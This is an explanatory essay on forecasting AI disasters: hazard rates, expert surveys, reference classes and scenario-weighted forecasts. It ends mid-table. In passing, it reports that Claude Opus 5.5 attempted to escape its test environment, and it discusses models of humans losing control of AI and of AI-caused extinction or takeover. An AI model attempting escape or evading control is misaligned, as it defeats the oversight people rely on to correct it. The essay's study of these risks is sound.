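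Forecasts that use more evidence can also change faster. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) reported that its expected dates had become only slightly earlier. Even the most aggressive version of its model gave less than a 4% chance that AI would be speeding up progress by November as much as METR's estimate later implied. Davidson's figure, by contrast, moves only from 1/370 to 1/371 after another year without AGI, because the only evidence it uses is whether AGI has arrived.

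### What hazard rates do experts imply?

Another way to get a rate is to ask people for probabilities and calculate a yearly rate from them. The running example comes from the Forecasting Research Institute's survey for Wave 9 of its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), conducted from 19 May to 10 June 2026. The median probability of such an event by the end of 2050 was 35% among the public, 62% among experts and 70% among superforecasters.

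The survey also asked when the event would happen if it did happen. Both experts and superforecasters put a quarter of the probability by 2031 and half by 2035. For the experts, that means a probability of 0.25 × 62% = 15.5% by 2031 and 31% by 2035. Converting these to cumulative hazards gives the hazard rate in each period:

| End of year | Experts' probability | Cumulative hazard | Average hazard rate since the previous date |
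|---|---|---|---|
| 2031 | 15.5% | 0.17 | 3% a year |
| 2035 | 31% | 0.37 | 5% a year |
| 2050 | 62% | 0.97 | 4% a year |

The same calculation for superforecasters gives about 3.5%, 6% and 5% a year. The public's 35% is equivalent to an average of 1.8% a year, less than half the experts' average.

Uncertainty about the true rate could explain the fall from 5% to 4% after 2035, even if experts don't expect AI to become safer. Forecasters who are unsure of the rate should lower their estimate if 2035 arrives without a disaster, as in the example with rates of 1% and 10%.

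These hazard rates are only approximate, because they come from multiplying the medians of two separate questions. Imagine three forecasters:

| | Chance by 2050 | Share of that chance by 2035 | Chance by 2035 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First forecaster | 62% | 20% | 12% |
| Second forecaster | 90% | 50% | 45% |
| Third forecaster | 20% | 90% | 18% |
| Median | 62% | 50% | 18% |

Multiplying the first two medians gives 31%, but the median forecaster's actual probability for 2035 is 18%. We would need the individual answers to know how large this error is in the survey.

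The calculation also assumes that the dates refer to an event before the end of 2050. If forecasters instead meant an event at any time, and gave it an 80% chance of ever happening, the probability by 2035 would be 40%, and the hazard rate would be about 7% a year from 2031 to 2035 and 3% a year afterwards.

Metaculus provides a rough check. Its October 2025 forecast of a 40% chance of at least 1,000 deaths or $200 billion in damage before 2032 implies a hazard rate of about 8% a year. The LEAP experts' forecast implied only about 3% a year over nearly the same period, for an event that could be much smaller. The two questions define AI's role differently, but that alone seems unlikely to make the larger event more likely. At least one of the groups was probably far from the true rate.

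The survey's experts gave much lower probabilities for a far worse event, an AI-related global catastrophe, which the survey defined as the death of more than a tenth of the world's population within five years. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026), they put the chance at 0.3% by 2030 and 2% by 2050, though their answers varied greatly with the assumed speed of AI progress. The overall figures imply a hazard rate of a little under 0.1% a year. Past data can't test a rate that low, because even 300 years without such a catastrophe would only rule out rates above about 1% a year.

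### How can exact wording change a date?

In Wave 9, experts also forecast when the US, the UK or the EU would first restrict the initial public release of an AI system on safety grounds. The median expert gave a 25% chance by 2028, 50% by 2030 and 75% by 2034. Those dates imply hazard rates of roughly 12% a year until the end of 2028, 20% for the next two years and 17% for the four after that.

On 12 June 2026, two days after the survey closed, the US government ordered the suspension of all foreign nationals' access to two Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. The order did not meet the resolution criteria because the question was about restrictions on a release, and Anthropic had already released both models.

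Someone who mainly wanted to know when a government would limit access to a powerful model had an answer within two days, but the official question remained open. If the question had covered restrictions on models already in use, its median date of 2030 would have been about four years too late.

The forecasters' reasons are relevant to both versions of the question. Those who expected an early restriction pointed to Anthropic's earlier decision to withhold a Mythos model voluntarily and to new EU powers that would begin in August 2026. Those who expected a late one argued that governments usually regulate how people use a product, not whether a company may release it. The US order fits that argument quite well, even though it came early. It is also evidence that a government is willing to act, so it could justify a higher hazard rate for the narrower event.

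Any citation of the 2030 median date therefore needs to include the wording. Summarizing the survey as "Experts expect governments to restrict AI in about 2030" would be misleading, and that summary was already out of date when the results appeared.

### Risk per month and risk per advance

Using a yearly hazard rate assumes that danger builds up with time, but some of it may build up with progress instead. In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, Gan (2026) models the risk that humans permanently lose control of AI as a combination of state hazard and step hazard. State hazard is the danger of keeping a system of a given capability in use, and it builds up every month. Step hazard is the danger of creating a more capable system whose properties nobody knows yet, and it builds up with each advance in capability, however long the advance takes. Davidson faced a similar choice when he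 defined a trial as either a year or an increase in computing power.

In Gan's model, the hazard rate at any moment is

(h + k × speed of advance) × e^(−S),

where h is the state hazard per month, k is the step hazard per unit of capability and S is the stock of safety knowledge. Both h and k can change as systems become more capable. Adding 0.69 to S halves both kinds of hazard.

The distinction between state and step hazard matters to a government that is considering slowing AI down. Gan's main scenario has a 75% chance of catastrophe over 18 months of rapid progress. That is a cumulative hazard of 1.39, half from state hazard and half from step hazard. If development took twice as long and the extra time produced no safety knowledge, state hazard would double to 1.39, step hazard would stay at 0.69, and the probability of catastrophe would rise to about 88%. If research during the extra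 time halved the hazard at every level of capability, the probability would fall to about 65%. A complete pause stops step hazard, but state hazard continues while people keep using existing systems.

Monthly rates can look small but add up over a year. The AI Futures Project has suggested a limit of 1% existential risk a month for each company. A company that ran at this limit for a year would have a cumulative hazard of 0.12, which gives about an 11% probability of existential catastrophe. If three companies each ran at the limit and their risks were independent, the probability would be about 30%.

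An average rate can also hide a sharp rise. In *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026), three quarters of the hazard falls in the last three of the 18 months, so the hazard rate is about 2% a month for the first 15 months and 35% a month for the last three, while the average is about 8%. A regulator who relied on the average would be too strict at first and far too lenient at the end.

The inputs to these calculations are judgements, not estimates from data. The 75% and the 18 months come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project. Gan assumed the even split between state and step hazard and the concentration of risk in the final months. He set the productivity of safety research to match another judgement from the same example, that regulation could cut the 75% to about 40%. He points out that nobody has measured how much a month of safety research reduces the hazard.

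He also considers a 25% chance of catastrophe instead of 75%, which cuts the cumulative hazard from 1.39 to 0.29. Some of his results look very precise, such as an international pause that could hold until month 18.9 in one example, but the decimal place comes from the arithmetic and doesn't make the inputs more certain. The model is more useful for showing which assumptions matter, such as how fast safety research works, than for estimating the risk.

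### What one hazard rate leaves out

The Parkfield forecast shows how much can depend on whether a hazard rate is constant. In *The Parkfield, California, Earthquake Prediction Experiment*, Bakun and Lindh (1985) set a 1993 deadline for the earthquake, which came nearly 12 years late. Their forecast was the first earthquake prediction that the US's national evaluation council had approved, according to *Earthquake prediction lessons from Parkfield Experiment* (1993).

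The gaps between the six earlier earthquakes were 24, 20, 21, 12 and 32 years, with a mean of about 22 and a standard deviation of about 7. If the gaps follow a bell curve, the hazard rate rises with time since the last earthquake, and the chance at the start of 1985 of an earthquake before 1993 would have been about 62%. With a constant hazard rate, it would have been about 30%. The official estimate of 95% would be right only if the fault were much more regular than its record suggests.

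The wait from 1966 to 2004 was 38 years. A wait at least that long had about a 1% chance under the bell curve and a 17% chance under a constant rate, so the long wait is evidence against a regular cycle. But with only five gaps to go on, a forecaster in 1985 could not have ruled out either pattern.

It is not even simple to say whether the prediction came true. *Comparison with the forecast*, from California's earthquake monitoring network (CISN), concludes that the 2004 earthquake fulfilled only some parts of the forecast. Jackson and Kagan add that the earthquake was not the kind predicted, and that the forecast left too many important details open to count as a proper earthquake prediction.

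For AI, a changing hazard rate can make a large difference to near-term plans. Two forecasters might both give the running example a 62% chance by the end of 2050. If one expects a constant hazard rate from mid-2026, that forecaster gives a 20% chance by the end of 2031. If the other expects the rate to start at zero in mid-2026 and rise steadily, the chance by the end of 2031 is only 5%. A government deciding whether to build an emergency response team this year or in five years needs to know which forecaster is right, and it can't tell from their shared figure for 2050.

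A yearly rate also leaves out warning signs. At Parkfield's average rate, the chance of a moderate earthquake in any three days is about 0.04%. In October 1992, forecasters raised it to 37%, roughly a thousand times higher, but no such earthquake followed. The earthquake that eventually came had no obvious precursors, so a forecaster who ignored possible warning signs would have done no worse. AI may be different, because many serious failures could follow near misses that engineers can recognise. The Forecasting Research Institute has built a dashboard on which AI models continually update their forecasts of catastrophic risks. Readers can quickly see when those forecasts change, but they would need a long record of outcomes to judge whether the changes were justified.

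Finally, a single rate combines different causes. The forecasters in Wave 9 most often expected the running example to come from errors that AI introduces into critical infrastructure, or from cyberattacks. Military systems came next, followed by transport accidents and people deliberately using AI as a weapon. Suppose a total hazard rate of 4% a year consists of 2% from infrastructure, 1% from cyberattacks and 1% from everything else. Safer control software that halved the infrastructure risk would lower the total to 3%. If infrastructure accounted for only 0.5%, the same software would barely change the total. The useful past cases also differ by cause, since a history of power cuts could help estimate the infrastructure risk but would help little with the risk from weapons.

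## Which past events should supply the base rate?

No set of past events is clearly the right one for forecasting a large AI disaster, and reasonable choices give very different base rates. For human extinction caused by AI, the rates range from almost zero to 67%. A base rate is still a useful starting point, because people who forecast by intuition tend to ignore how often similar events have happened. But the forecaster needs to show how much the answer depends on which past events are counted.

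### The reference class problem

Every event belongs to many classes, and an outcome can be common in one and rare in another. In the running example, the threshold is 50 deaths. AI increasingly controls vehicles and industrial equipment, so a forecaster could group it with railways, aircraft, dams and chemical plants. All of these have had single accidents that killed more than 50 people, which gives a base rate near 100%. AI is also an information technology, like the telegraph, telephone and television, and that class gives a base rate near zero. AI belongs in both classes, and nothing about the disaster itself determines which base rate to use.

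Philosophers call this the reference class problem. Hans Reichenbach, who defined probability as a long-run frequency, recommended the narrowest class for which reliable statistics exist. An insurer who knows a driver's age and city should therefore look at drivers of that age in that city. The rule gives no answer for a 20-year-old village driver if 8% of 20-year-old drivers have an accident each year, 3% of village drivers do, and nobody has figures for 20-year-olds in villages. For AI, the narrowest class contains only AI, and there are no reliable statistics on AI disasters.

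Hájek, in *The reference class problem is your problem too*, argues that every major interpretation of probability has its own version of the reference class problem. Someone who treats a probability as a degree of belief still has to decide which frequencies should shape that belief. *Reference Class Problem and Probabilities in the Individual Case* (2023) also identifies the difficulty as choosing which objective facts ought to constrain a belief.

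*Resolving the Reference Class Problem at Scale* argues that statistical tools can reduce the problem for someone who makes many predictions at once, but can't solve it for an individual case. An insurer can try several ways of classifying a million drivers and keep the one that best predicts their claims, but nobody can do that for the first major AI disaster.

### Why use base rates at all?

The psychologists Kahneman and Tversky found in *On the Psychology of Prediction, No. 4* that people judge an outcome likely when it resembles their impression of the case, and pay little attention to how common the outcome is. Both naive and sophisticated subjects did this. A detailed story about an AI disaster can therefore feel probable because each step fits what people believe about AI, even if such disasters are rare.

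Kahneman and Tversky later proposed a correction. The forecaster starts from the average of the reference class and moves towards the intuitive estimate only as far as such estimates deserve:

corrected estimate = class average + ρ × (intuitive estimate − class average),

where ρ is the correlation between past intuitive estimates and what happened. Suppose that similar projects ran 40% over budget on average, a manager expects 10%, and ρ is 0.3. The corrected estimate is 40% − 0.3 × 30%, or 31%.

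This method suits large construction projects well. *The outside view* describes the researcher Bent Flyvbjerg's database of major projects, which shows that planners typically overestimate demand for rail projects by 51%. Decision-makers have used the database for the Edinburgh Tram and London's Crossrail. People forecasting AI events have no such collection of finished cases to average, and no record of past estimates from which to calculate ρ.

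### Freitas-Groff's reference classes

Freitas-Groff (2023), in *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover*, made what he believed was the first attempt to collect reference classes for the risk from superhuman AGI. Five of them bear on human extinction within 50 years:

| Reference class | What he measured | Range | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Newly capable species | Share of other species that die out because of them | 0–67% | 6.69% | 0.524% |
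| Threatening inventions | Chance of extinction, given that none has caused it | 0.61–6.33% | 3.94% | 2.78% |
| Consumer products | Share with a serious defect | Near 0–58.5% | 2.29% | 0.0645% |
| AI systems so far | Chance of 8 billion deaths, extrapolated from incidents | 0–0.104% | 0.0718% | 0.139% |
| Other extinction threats | Chance of extinction from asteroids, pandemics and so on | 0–0.056% | 0.00539% | 0.000365% |

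Much of the range for newly capable species depends on which species count. About half of all large-animal species died out shortly after humans arrived. If humans are the only newly capable species, the base rate is 50%. If all eight great ape species count, and only humans caused extinctions, the average falls to 6.25%. With all 450 primate species, it is 0.11%. (The 67% comes from counting genera, which are groups of related species.) Freitas-Groff also included mammals that people introduced to islands. Each extra predator slightly raised a bird species' chance of dying out, while plant-eaters had no effect.

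These extinctions took thousands of years, so he also had to decide how much of the effect would occur within 50 years. He gave half the weight to the assumption that AI would be as slow as a biological species, which set the figures based on humans to zero. He gave the other half to the assumption that AI's progress depends on how much computation it performs, which left those figures unchanged.

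For inventions, he used a relative of Laplace's rule that starts with half an imaginary success and half an imaginary failure. After n threatening inventions without an extinction, the chance for the next one is

1 / (2n + 2).

Over ten years, his estimate is 4.5% if he counts about ten broad categories of invention and 0.5% if he counts about 90 separate inventions. Laplace's rule would have roughly doubled both figures. The record of past inventions is also weaker evidence of safety than it seems, because if one had killed everyone, nobody would be here to count them.

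Freitas-Groff thinks the incident data provide little evidence about extinction. None of the curves he fitted to deaths from AI incidents passed a test of fit, which left him in a much worse position than researchers who extrapolated from thousands of terrorist attacks. He also had little confidence in the data on product defects, since a faulty car part is very different from an AI that pursues the wrong goals.

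When averaging, he started with equal weights, reduced those of near-duplicate classes and sometimes raised those of classes that seemed especially apt. Newly capable species got the most weight overall, followed by other extinction threats. His estimate of the chance of extinction was 3.75% using the arithmetic mean and 0.032% using the geometric mean.

These figures describe the first 50 years after superhuman AGI exists, although he presents them in his summary as probabilities by 2070. The two sets of probabilities would match only if AGI had arrived almost immediately. Otherwise the forecaster must also allow for the chance that it arrives late or never, which lowers both numbers.

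He also estimated the share of humanity's resources that AI might control, using classes such as governments and corporations. The averages were 16% to 26%, far above those for extinction, partly because history contains many takeovers of resources and no human extinctions.

### Why do the two averages differ so much?

The arithmetic mean adds the estimates and divides by their number. Freitas-Groff's geometric mean first converts each probability p into odds, p/(1 − p). It then multiplies the n odds together, takes the nth root and converts the result back into a probability. Two estimates are enough to show the difference:

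| Estimates | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean of odds |
|---|---|---|
| 10% and 0.1% | 5.05% | 1.04% |
| 10% and 0.001% | 5.00% | 0.11% |
| 50% and 0.1% | 25.05% | 3.07% |

A single very low estimate can greatly reduce the geometric mean. Cutting the lower estimate a hundredfold reduces the geometric mean to about a tenth of its value, but hardly changes the arithmetic mean, which depends mostly on the highest estimates.

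The arithmetic mean is right if one estimate is correct but the forecaster doesn't know which. Suppose AI is equally likely to resemble a new species, with a 10% risk, or an ordinary invention, with a 0.1% risk. The overall risk is then half of 10% plus half of 0.1%, or 5.05%. The geometric mean makes more sense if both estimates are rough measurements of the same quantity, and each is as likely to be ten times too high as ten times too low.

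Forecasters often use the geometric mean to combine several people's forecasts. Six members of Samotsvety gave probabilities from 1% to 40% that AI would cause more than a million deaths in at least one of the next ten years. The geometric mean of their odds gives 9.7%, while the arithmetic mean is 17.3%.

The arithmetic mean seems easier to justify for reference classes, because the classes reflect different views of what kind of thing AI is. If so, Freitas-Groff's 3.75% is a better summary than his 0.032%. But the result then depends heavily on the weight given to the most alarming class. Moving one percentage point of weight from an estimate near zero to the estimate of 67% adds about 0.67 percentage points to the result.

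Zeros cause a further problem, since one zero makes the whole geometric mean zero. Freitas-Groff replaced each zero with the next-lowest estimate. The first two rows of the table show how much this can matter, because a forecaster who replaced a zero with 0.1% would get a result ten times higher than one who used 0.001%. In the class of AI systems so far, his geometric mean is higher than his arithmetic mean, which can't happen when both use the same numbers and weights. The reason appears to be that he replaced the zeros only for the geometric mean. (It is also above the stated maximum, which looks like a ten-year figure left in the 50-year table.)

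### What does the history of catastrophes add?

Steinhardt, in *Analyzing the Historical Rate of Catastrophes*, used a reference class with many actual cases. He collected wars, famines, epidemics, natural disasters and forced labour from Wikipedia's lists and divided each death toll by the world population at the time. He counted an event as a strict catastrophe if it lasted less than ten years and killed at least 1% of humanity. He found 17, 11 of them since 1500, or about 2% a year over that period.

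Among events of this size, death rates roughly followed a power law with an exponent of 1. Events that kill 10% of humanity should therefore be a tenth as common as those that kill 1%, at 0.2% a year, which gives about a 5% chance in 25 years. That rate implies about one such event since 1500, so it relies more on the fitted curve than on a count. The same curve predicts too many smaller events. It implies 0.2 events a year that kill at least 0.1% of humanity, while the recorded rate is 0.08.

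The base rate also depends on the period chosen. Steinhardt counts 16 major famines, wars and epidemics in the first half of the 20th century and three in the second. A forecaster who used only the years since 1950 would get a much lower rate, but would have to assume that the causes of the decline will last. Steinhardt thinks better food production probably will, and is less sure about peace between the great powers. He also suspects that many earlier catastrophes are missing from the count because records were poor.

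Steinhardt considers measuring time by economic growth instead of years. Davidson faced a similar choice between calendar years and computing power. World output has doubled as many times since 1900 as it did between the year 0 and 1900. If catastrophes happened at a constant rate per doubling, they should now be far more common per decade than they used to be, but Steinhardt doesn't see this in his data.

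Steinhardt argues that base rates are useful even when the present differs greatly from the past, because they help to identify which differences matter. People have invented many technologies, and none has directly caused a catastrophe by his definition, so being a new technology is not enough to put AI's risk far above the historical rate. A forecaster should instead look for features that AI shares with the things that have caused catastrophes.

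He finds two similarities between AI and the causes of past catastrophes. Epidemics and invasive species spread by copying themselves, and AI systems can copy themselves too. Wars and overhunting required large groups to coordinate, which developers could train AI systems to do. For these reasons, he expects AI to raise the chance of a catastrophe that kills a tenth of humanity within 25 years from 5% to 15%.

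Two thirds of his 15% therefore comes from his own judgement about AI. He could learn from the historical record which features to look for, but not how much they raise the risk. Computer viruses have copied themselves for decades without killing 1% of humanity, so self-copying alone can't be enough to cause that many deaths.

Steinhardt's work on extinct species shows again how much the base rate for extinction depends on the reference class. In the fossil record, a species has roughly a one in a million chance of dying out each year, or 0.005% over 50 years. That is about 1,300 times lower than Freitas-Groff's arithmetic mean for species that meet a newly capable species.

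### Does any class fit extinction from AI?

In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Narayanan and Kapoor argue that no class of past events supplies a base rate for AI existential risk. They say a base rate is more reliable the more closely the process behind the past cases resembles the process behind the new one. Coin tosses are at the reliable end of this scale. Estimates for car accidents might vary by 20% depending on the choice of data, which is good enough for an insurer.

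Base rates are harder to choose for political events. Philip Tetlock points out that a Greek exit from the euro would have been the first of its kind, but also a failed negotiation, a withdrawal from an international agreement and a forced currency conversion. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that such classes can be useful. They consider it much harder to find a useful class for extinction from AI, though they call the difference "a matter of degree, not kind".

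They mainly argue that the risk depends on two uncertain questions, whether anyone can build superintelligent AI and whether humans would lose control of it. The fate of the mammoths, the industrial revolution and past accidents provide no evidence on either. Asteroids are a rare exception among extinction threats, because scientists have observed thousands of small impacts and can use physics to work out the frequency and effects of large ones.

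Forecasters' records on other questions don't show whose estimate of a very small risk to trust. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine one forecaster who knows every true probability and another who also knows them but never gives an estimate below 1%. If the true probabilities are spread evenly from 0% to 100%, the two forecasters differ on only one question in a hundred, and only slightly. With a common scoring rule, it would take about 100 million questions to show reliably that the first forecaster is better. No real track record is long enough to distinguish someone who is right about very small risks from someone who exaggerates them.

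This is a strong case against treating 3.75% or 0.032% as a measurement. It doesn't support a low probability, though, because a lack of evidence leaves high and low estimates equally unsupported. Narayanan and Kapoor answer that the burden of proof falls on those who want governments to restrict people's freedom. That argument concerns what justifies a law, and they don't object to using such forecasts in research or to inform private decisions.

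Freitas-Groff responds by reporting many classes together. In the usual exchange, which critics call "reference class tennis", each side answers the other's class with one of its own. He thinks comparing classes is still informative because some are more plausible than others, and because it shows which class a person must rely on to reach a given number. In his collection, only the effect of humans on large animals gives a chance of extinction well above 50%. Someone who puts the risk at 80% therefore has to explain why that case is the right one, or offer other evidence.

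The critique is also weaker for smaller events. Past technologies have caused many accidents with 50 deaths, and some of those accidents involved automatic systems. A base rate for the running example would still depend on the reference class, but the forecaster could at least count real cases.

### Adjusting a base rate

Freitas-Groff presents his numbers as a starting point, and the best forecasters in Tetlock's research typically begin with a base rate and then adjust it. Samotsvety did this for pandemics. Four pandemics in the last 100 years killed enough people to count, which gives a 33.5% chance of at least one in the next decade. The group's members then considered better treatments, the lessons of COVID and the risk that the public would refuse new restrictions, and their combined forecast was 22%.

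The size of an adjustment should depend on how strong the evidence is. In terms of odds, the rule is

new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio,

where the likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the evidence would be if the event were going to happen than if it were not. To get from 3.75% to 10%, a forecaster needs evidence with a ratio of about 3. Starting from 0.032%, the ratio must be about 350. Two people who find the same argument moderately convincing can therefore end up far apart because they started from different averages.

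A forecaster should also avoid counting the same fact twice. Someone who compares AI with a newly capable species has already assumed AI will be more intelligent than humans. Raising the estimate again because of AI's intelligence would be a mistake, unless the gap between AI and humans is larger than the one between humans and other animals.

### Choosing a class to suit the answer

People who are free to choose the reference class can easily pick one that supports what they already believe. Someone worried about AI will find the mammoths a natural comparison, while someone who isn't will think of earlier inventions that caused needless alarm. Both can be honest, since each comparison has some merit.

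The range can be wide even when nobody has a stake in the answer. Samotsvety lists several estimates of the chance, per decade, of a solar storm as large as the one in 1859:

| Method | Chance per decade |
|---|---|
| Fit a curve to storms since 1957 | 0.7% |
| Assume a 50% chance that the 165-year wait since 1859 doubles | 4.1% |
| Use reconstructions of earlier storms | 6.4% |
| Apply Laplace's rule from 1859 | 11.3% |
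| Apply Laplace's rule and include the storm of 1921 | 17.2% |

An advocate for stronger power grids could quote the last figure and an opponent the first, and both would be using a recognised method.

A forecaster can choose the reference classes, the rule for including cases and the weights before calculating anything, and ideally publish them, so that no class is dropped because its result is inconvenient. This doesn't help much if the forecaster already knows roughly what each class will show. It would be better to have people with opposing views agree on the list of classes.

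The other remedy is a sensitivity table, which repeats the calculation with different choices. Combining Freitas-Groff's averages for the five classes in several ways gives:

| Weights | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean of odds |
|---|---|---|
| Equal | 2.6% | 0.09% |
| Half on newly capable species, the rest equal | 4.1% | 0.17% |
| Equal, without newly capable species | 1.6% | 0.06% |
| Equal, without other extinction threats | 3.2% | 0.34% |

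Switching from one kind of average to the other changes the result by a factor of between 9 and 30, while changing the weights changes the arithmetic mean by a factor of less than three. Critics who argue about whether the mammoths belong in the calculation are therefore overlooking a choice that matters more. A sensitivity table can't include a reference class that nobody thought of, so the real uncertainty is at least as wide as the table's range.

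### The details that a base rate discards

A base rate ignores whatever sets the new case apart from the rest of its class. Large animals had no influence over what humans were like, but people design AI systems, test them and can decide not to release them. Freitas-Groff says his figures for newly capable species may be too high for this reason. He adds that they may instead be too low, because an AI able to improve itself could become far more capable than humans ever were.

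A narrower class can restore some of these details. Humans seem to have wiped out 62–80% of large animals in the Americas and Australia, where they arrived suddenly, but only 11–26% in Africa and Eurasia. Steinhardt explains that animals there had evolved alongside humans or their ancestors and had time to develop defences. Freitas-Groff treats the contrast as a possible analogy for a sudden jump in AI capabilities. But each narrower class has fewer cases, and this comparison covers only a few continents and a single species of hunter.

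Other details have no counterpart in the past. Claude Opus 5.5's attempts to escape its test environment are direct evidence about how AI systems behave, but they would not change a count of extinct mammals or past inventions. The base rate would also be the same for a company that tests its models for months and one that releases them untested. A government choosing between two safety laws needs to know how much each would reduce the risk, but the base rate is the same under both.

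## What does a forecast that assumes a scenario tell us?

Unlike a base rate, which is the same however AI develops, a scenario-conditional forecast depends on the future it assumes. It can show, for example, that experts expect about 50% more cybercrime if AI progress is rapid than if it is slow. But it doesn't show how likely rapid progress is, or how much crime a government could prevent by slowing AI down.

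### What the scenarios describe

Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, asked economists, AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public to consider three scenarios for the end of 2030:

| | Slow | Moderate | Rapid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Role of AI | Capable assistant | Effective collaborator | Better than humans at most mental and physical tasks |
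| Freelance software jobs | Does half of those that take a human a day | Does almost all of those that take five days | Surpasses all freelancers |
| Research | Writes literature reviews like a capable PhD student | Runs labs that quickly improve solar cells | Does years of research in months or days |
| Robots | Unload dishwashers in some homes | Do the dishes as fast as humans | Help in any home or factory |

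The scenarios describe what AI can do, not how widely people use it. A capability counts only if AI is as cheap and reliable as a human. Because progress may be uneven, respondents choose the scenario that fits best overall. The Forecasting Research Institute uses very similar scenarios in LEAP.

### Forecasts for slow and rapid progress

In LEAP's Wave 9, the median expert gave these forecasts:

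| | Slow progress | Rapid progress |
|---|---|---|
| Cybercrime losses reported to the FBI, 2026 | $25 billion | $31 billion |
| The same, 2028 | $35 billion | $50 billion |
| The same, 2031 | $46 billion | $70 billion |
| AI-related global catastrophe by 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| The same, by 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| The same, by 2100 | 2% | 10% |

Reported cybercrime losses doubled from $10.3 billion in 2022 to nearly $21 billion in 2025, a rise of about 27% a year. At that pace they would reach about $87 billion in 2031. The median expert therefore expects growth to slow even if AI progress is rapid, although experts also gave a one-in-four chance that losses would reach at least $93 billion in that case. Someone who saw only the gap between $46 billion and $70 billion could easily miss the expected slowdown.

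The survey also asked how many of the world's ten largest economies the Economist Intelligence Unit's Democracy Index will class as authoritarian. China and Russia are in that class now, and the median expert expects the number to stay at about two through 2040. Assuming rapid AI progress, the median expert gives a 25% chance that the number will be at least four by 2040 and a 5% chance that it will be at least five.

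Asking how many of eight named democracies will become authoritarian replaces eight questions with one. If all eight had the same independent chance, each would need about a 12% chance for there to be a 25% chance that at least two did. The chance of at least three would then be 6%, close to the experts' 5%. But the chance of at least two would also be 25% if two countries each had an independent 50% chance and the other six had none. The forecast can help a company that operates in all eight countries, but a German or Indian voter learns little from it about their own country.

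### Combining scenarios into one forecast

Over all scenarios s, the overall probability of an outcome A is the weighted sum

P(A) = Σ P(A|s) P(s).

The same formula works for averages. On average, the economists surveyed by Karger and colleagues gave the slow scenario a probability of 38.6%, the moderate one 47.4% and the rapid one 14.0%. Their median forecasts for yearly US economic growth in 2025–2029 were 2.0%, 2.6% and 3.3%. The weighted average is

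0.386 × 2.0% + 0.474 × 2.6% + 0.140 × 3.3% = 2.47%,

which is almost identical to the 2.5% they gave when asked without a scenario.

The match is not always this close. The economists forecast that people would use generative AI in 8.0%, 12.9% and 24.2% of work hours in 2030 under the three scenarios. The weighted average is 12.6%, but their forecast without a scenario was 10.1%. The formula needn't hold for medians taken over many people, so this gap doesn't prove that anyone was inconsistent.

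Some individual economists appear to have given inconsistent forecasts. Suppose someone's overall forecast for growth has a standard deviation of 1 percentage point, and so a variance of 1. They also give rapid progress a 30% chance and say growth would then have a standard deviation of 2 points. The rapid scenario would contribute at least 0.3 × 2² = 1.2 to the overall variance, which is more than the total. When Karger and colleagues fitted distributions to the economists' answers, they found contradictions of this kind in 11% to 21% of cases, depending on the question. Some of these may come from the choice of distribution rather than the economists' beliefs.

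A forecaster can also use such a mismatch to improve a forecast. *Conditional Forecasting as Model Parameterization* (Molly, 2025) describes an expert who first gives an event a 10% chance. The expert then estimates how likely a related development is, and how likely the event is with and without it. Combining these estimates gives 13%. In Molly's view, the change shows that thinking about the related development was informative.

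### The event question returns in the weights

To use the formula, a forecaster has to estimate how likely rapid AI progress is. That question is also about a single event and is hard for the same reasons as the original. The middle half of the economists gave the rapid scenario a probability between 6.7% and 20%.

Different methods also give very different dates for advanced AI. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) reports that prediction markets and models based on computing power put AGI in the 2030s, while the latest large expert survey gave a median of 2047 for a similar milestone, 13 years earlier than the median a year before. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the median expert gave AGI an 80% chance of arriving before 2100 and, if it did, a 25% chance of arriving by 2039, which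 together imply about a 20% chance by 2039. The AI Futures Project's 35–65% chance before 2028, for a more demanding milestone, would justify a far higher weight on rapid progress than the economists' 14%.

The weights matter more when forecasts differ more between scenarios. Raising the weight on rapid progress from 14% to 50%, and shrinking the other two in proportion, raises forecast economic growth only from 2.5% to 2.8%. The same change has a larger effect on the forecast risk of an AI-related catastrophe by 2100. Experts put that risk at 2% under slow progress and 10% under rapid progress. If we assume it is 4% under moderate progress, the overall risk rises from 4.1% to 6.6%.

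For economic growth, uncertainty about what would happen within each scenario is the bigger problem. Karger and colleagues attribute about 95% of the variance in the economists' forecasts for 2030 to uncertainty and disagreement within scenarios. Disagreement about growth in a given scenario accounts for 16% of the total variance, while disagreement about which scenario will occur accounts for 0.3%. Learning that progress would be slow or moderate would lower the standard deviation only from 1.49 to 1.36 percentage points. Learning that it would be rapid would raise it to 1.98, because the economists are less sure what that world would look like.

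The LEAP experts' overall forecasts of an AI-related catastrophe, 0.3% by 2030 and 2% by 2050, each lie about a quarter of the way from the forecast that assumes slow progress to the one that assumes rapid progress. If those were the only two scenarios, the experts would be giving rapid progress a weight of about 25%. With a moderate scenario in between, that weight would be lower.

### Can a survey measure the weights directly?

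The institute reported that the average expert in LEAP's first survey gave rapid progress a 23% chance, but the survey had asked what percentage of LEAP panelists would, at the end of 2030, choose "rapid" as the best description of progress. *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, by titotal, shows why the two numbers can differ.

Suppose a respondent gives rapid progress a 23% chance. The respondent also expects 90% of panelists to choose "rapid" if progress is rapid and 20% to choose it otherwise. The expected share is then

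0.23 × 90% + 0.77 × 20% = 36%.

This is the best answer if the survey scores people by squared error, as LEAP did. If it scored them by absolute error, the best answer would be 20%, the most likely share. Most readers wanted to know the 23%, which differs from both answers.

At least one superforecaster has said that he misread the question, and others probably did too. The institute has corrected its report, *Introducing LEAP*, which now says that the average expert expects 23% of panelists to choose "rapid" and 28% to choose "slow". The institute had a good reason for the complicated wording, since people may still disagree in 2030 about which scenario occurred, but votes are easy to count. titotal suggests asking for both numbers, one to learn what experts believe and the other to score them.

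### Projections of incidents under different supervision

Other scenario forecasts vary how governments supervise AI rather than how fast AI improves. *Supervision policies can shape long-term risk management in general-purpose AI models* (Cebrian, Gómez and Fernández Llorca, 2025) projected the number of incidents and hazards in the OECD's monitor, using data from January 2018 to October 2024. During that period, the monthly count rose from about 20 to a peak of 844 in early 2024.

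| Scenario | Monthly incidents and hazards by 2030 |
|---|---|
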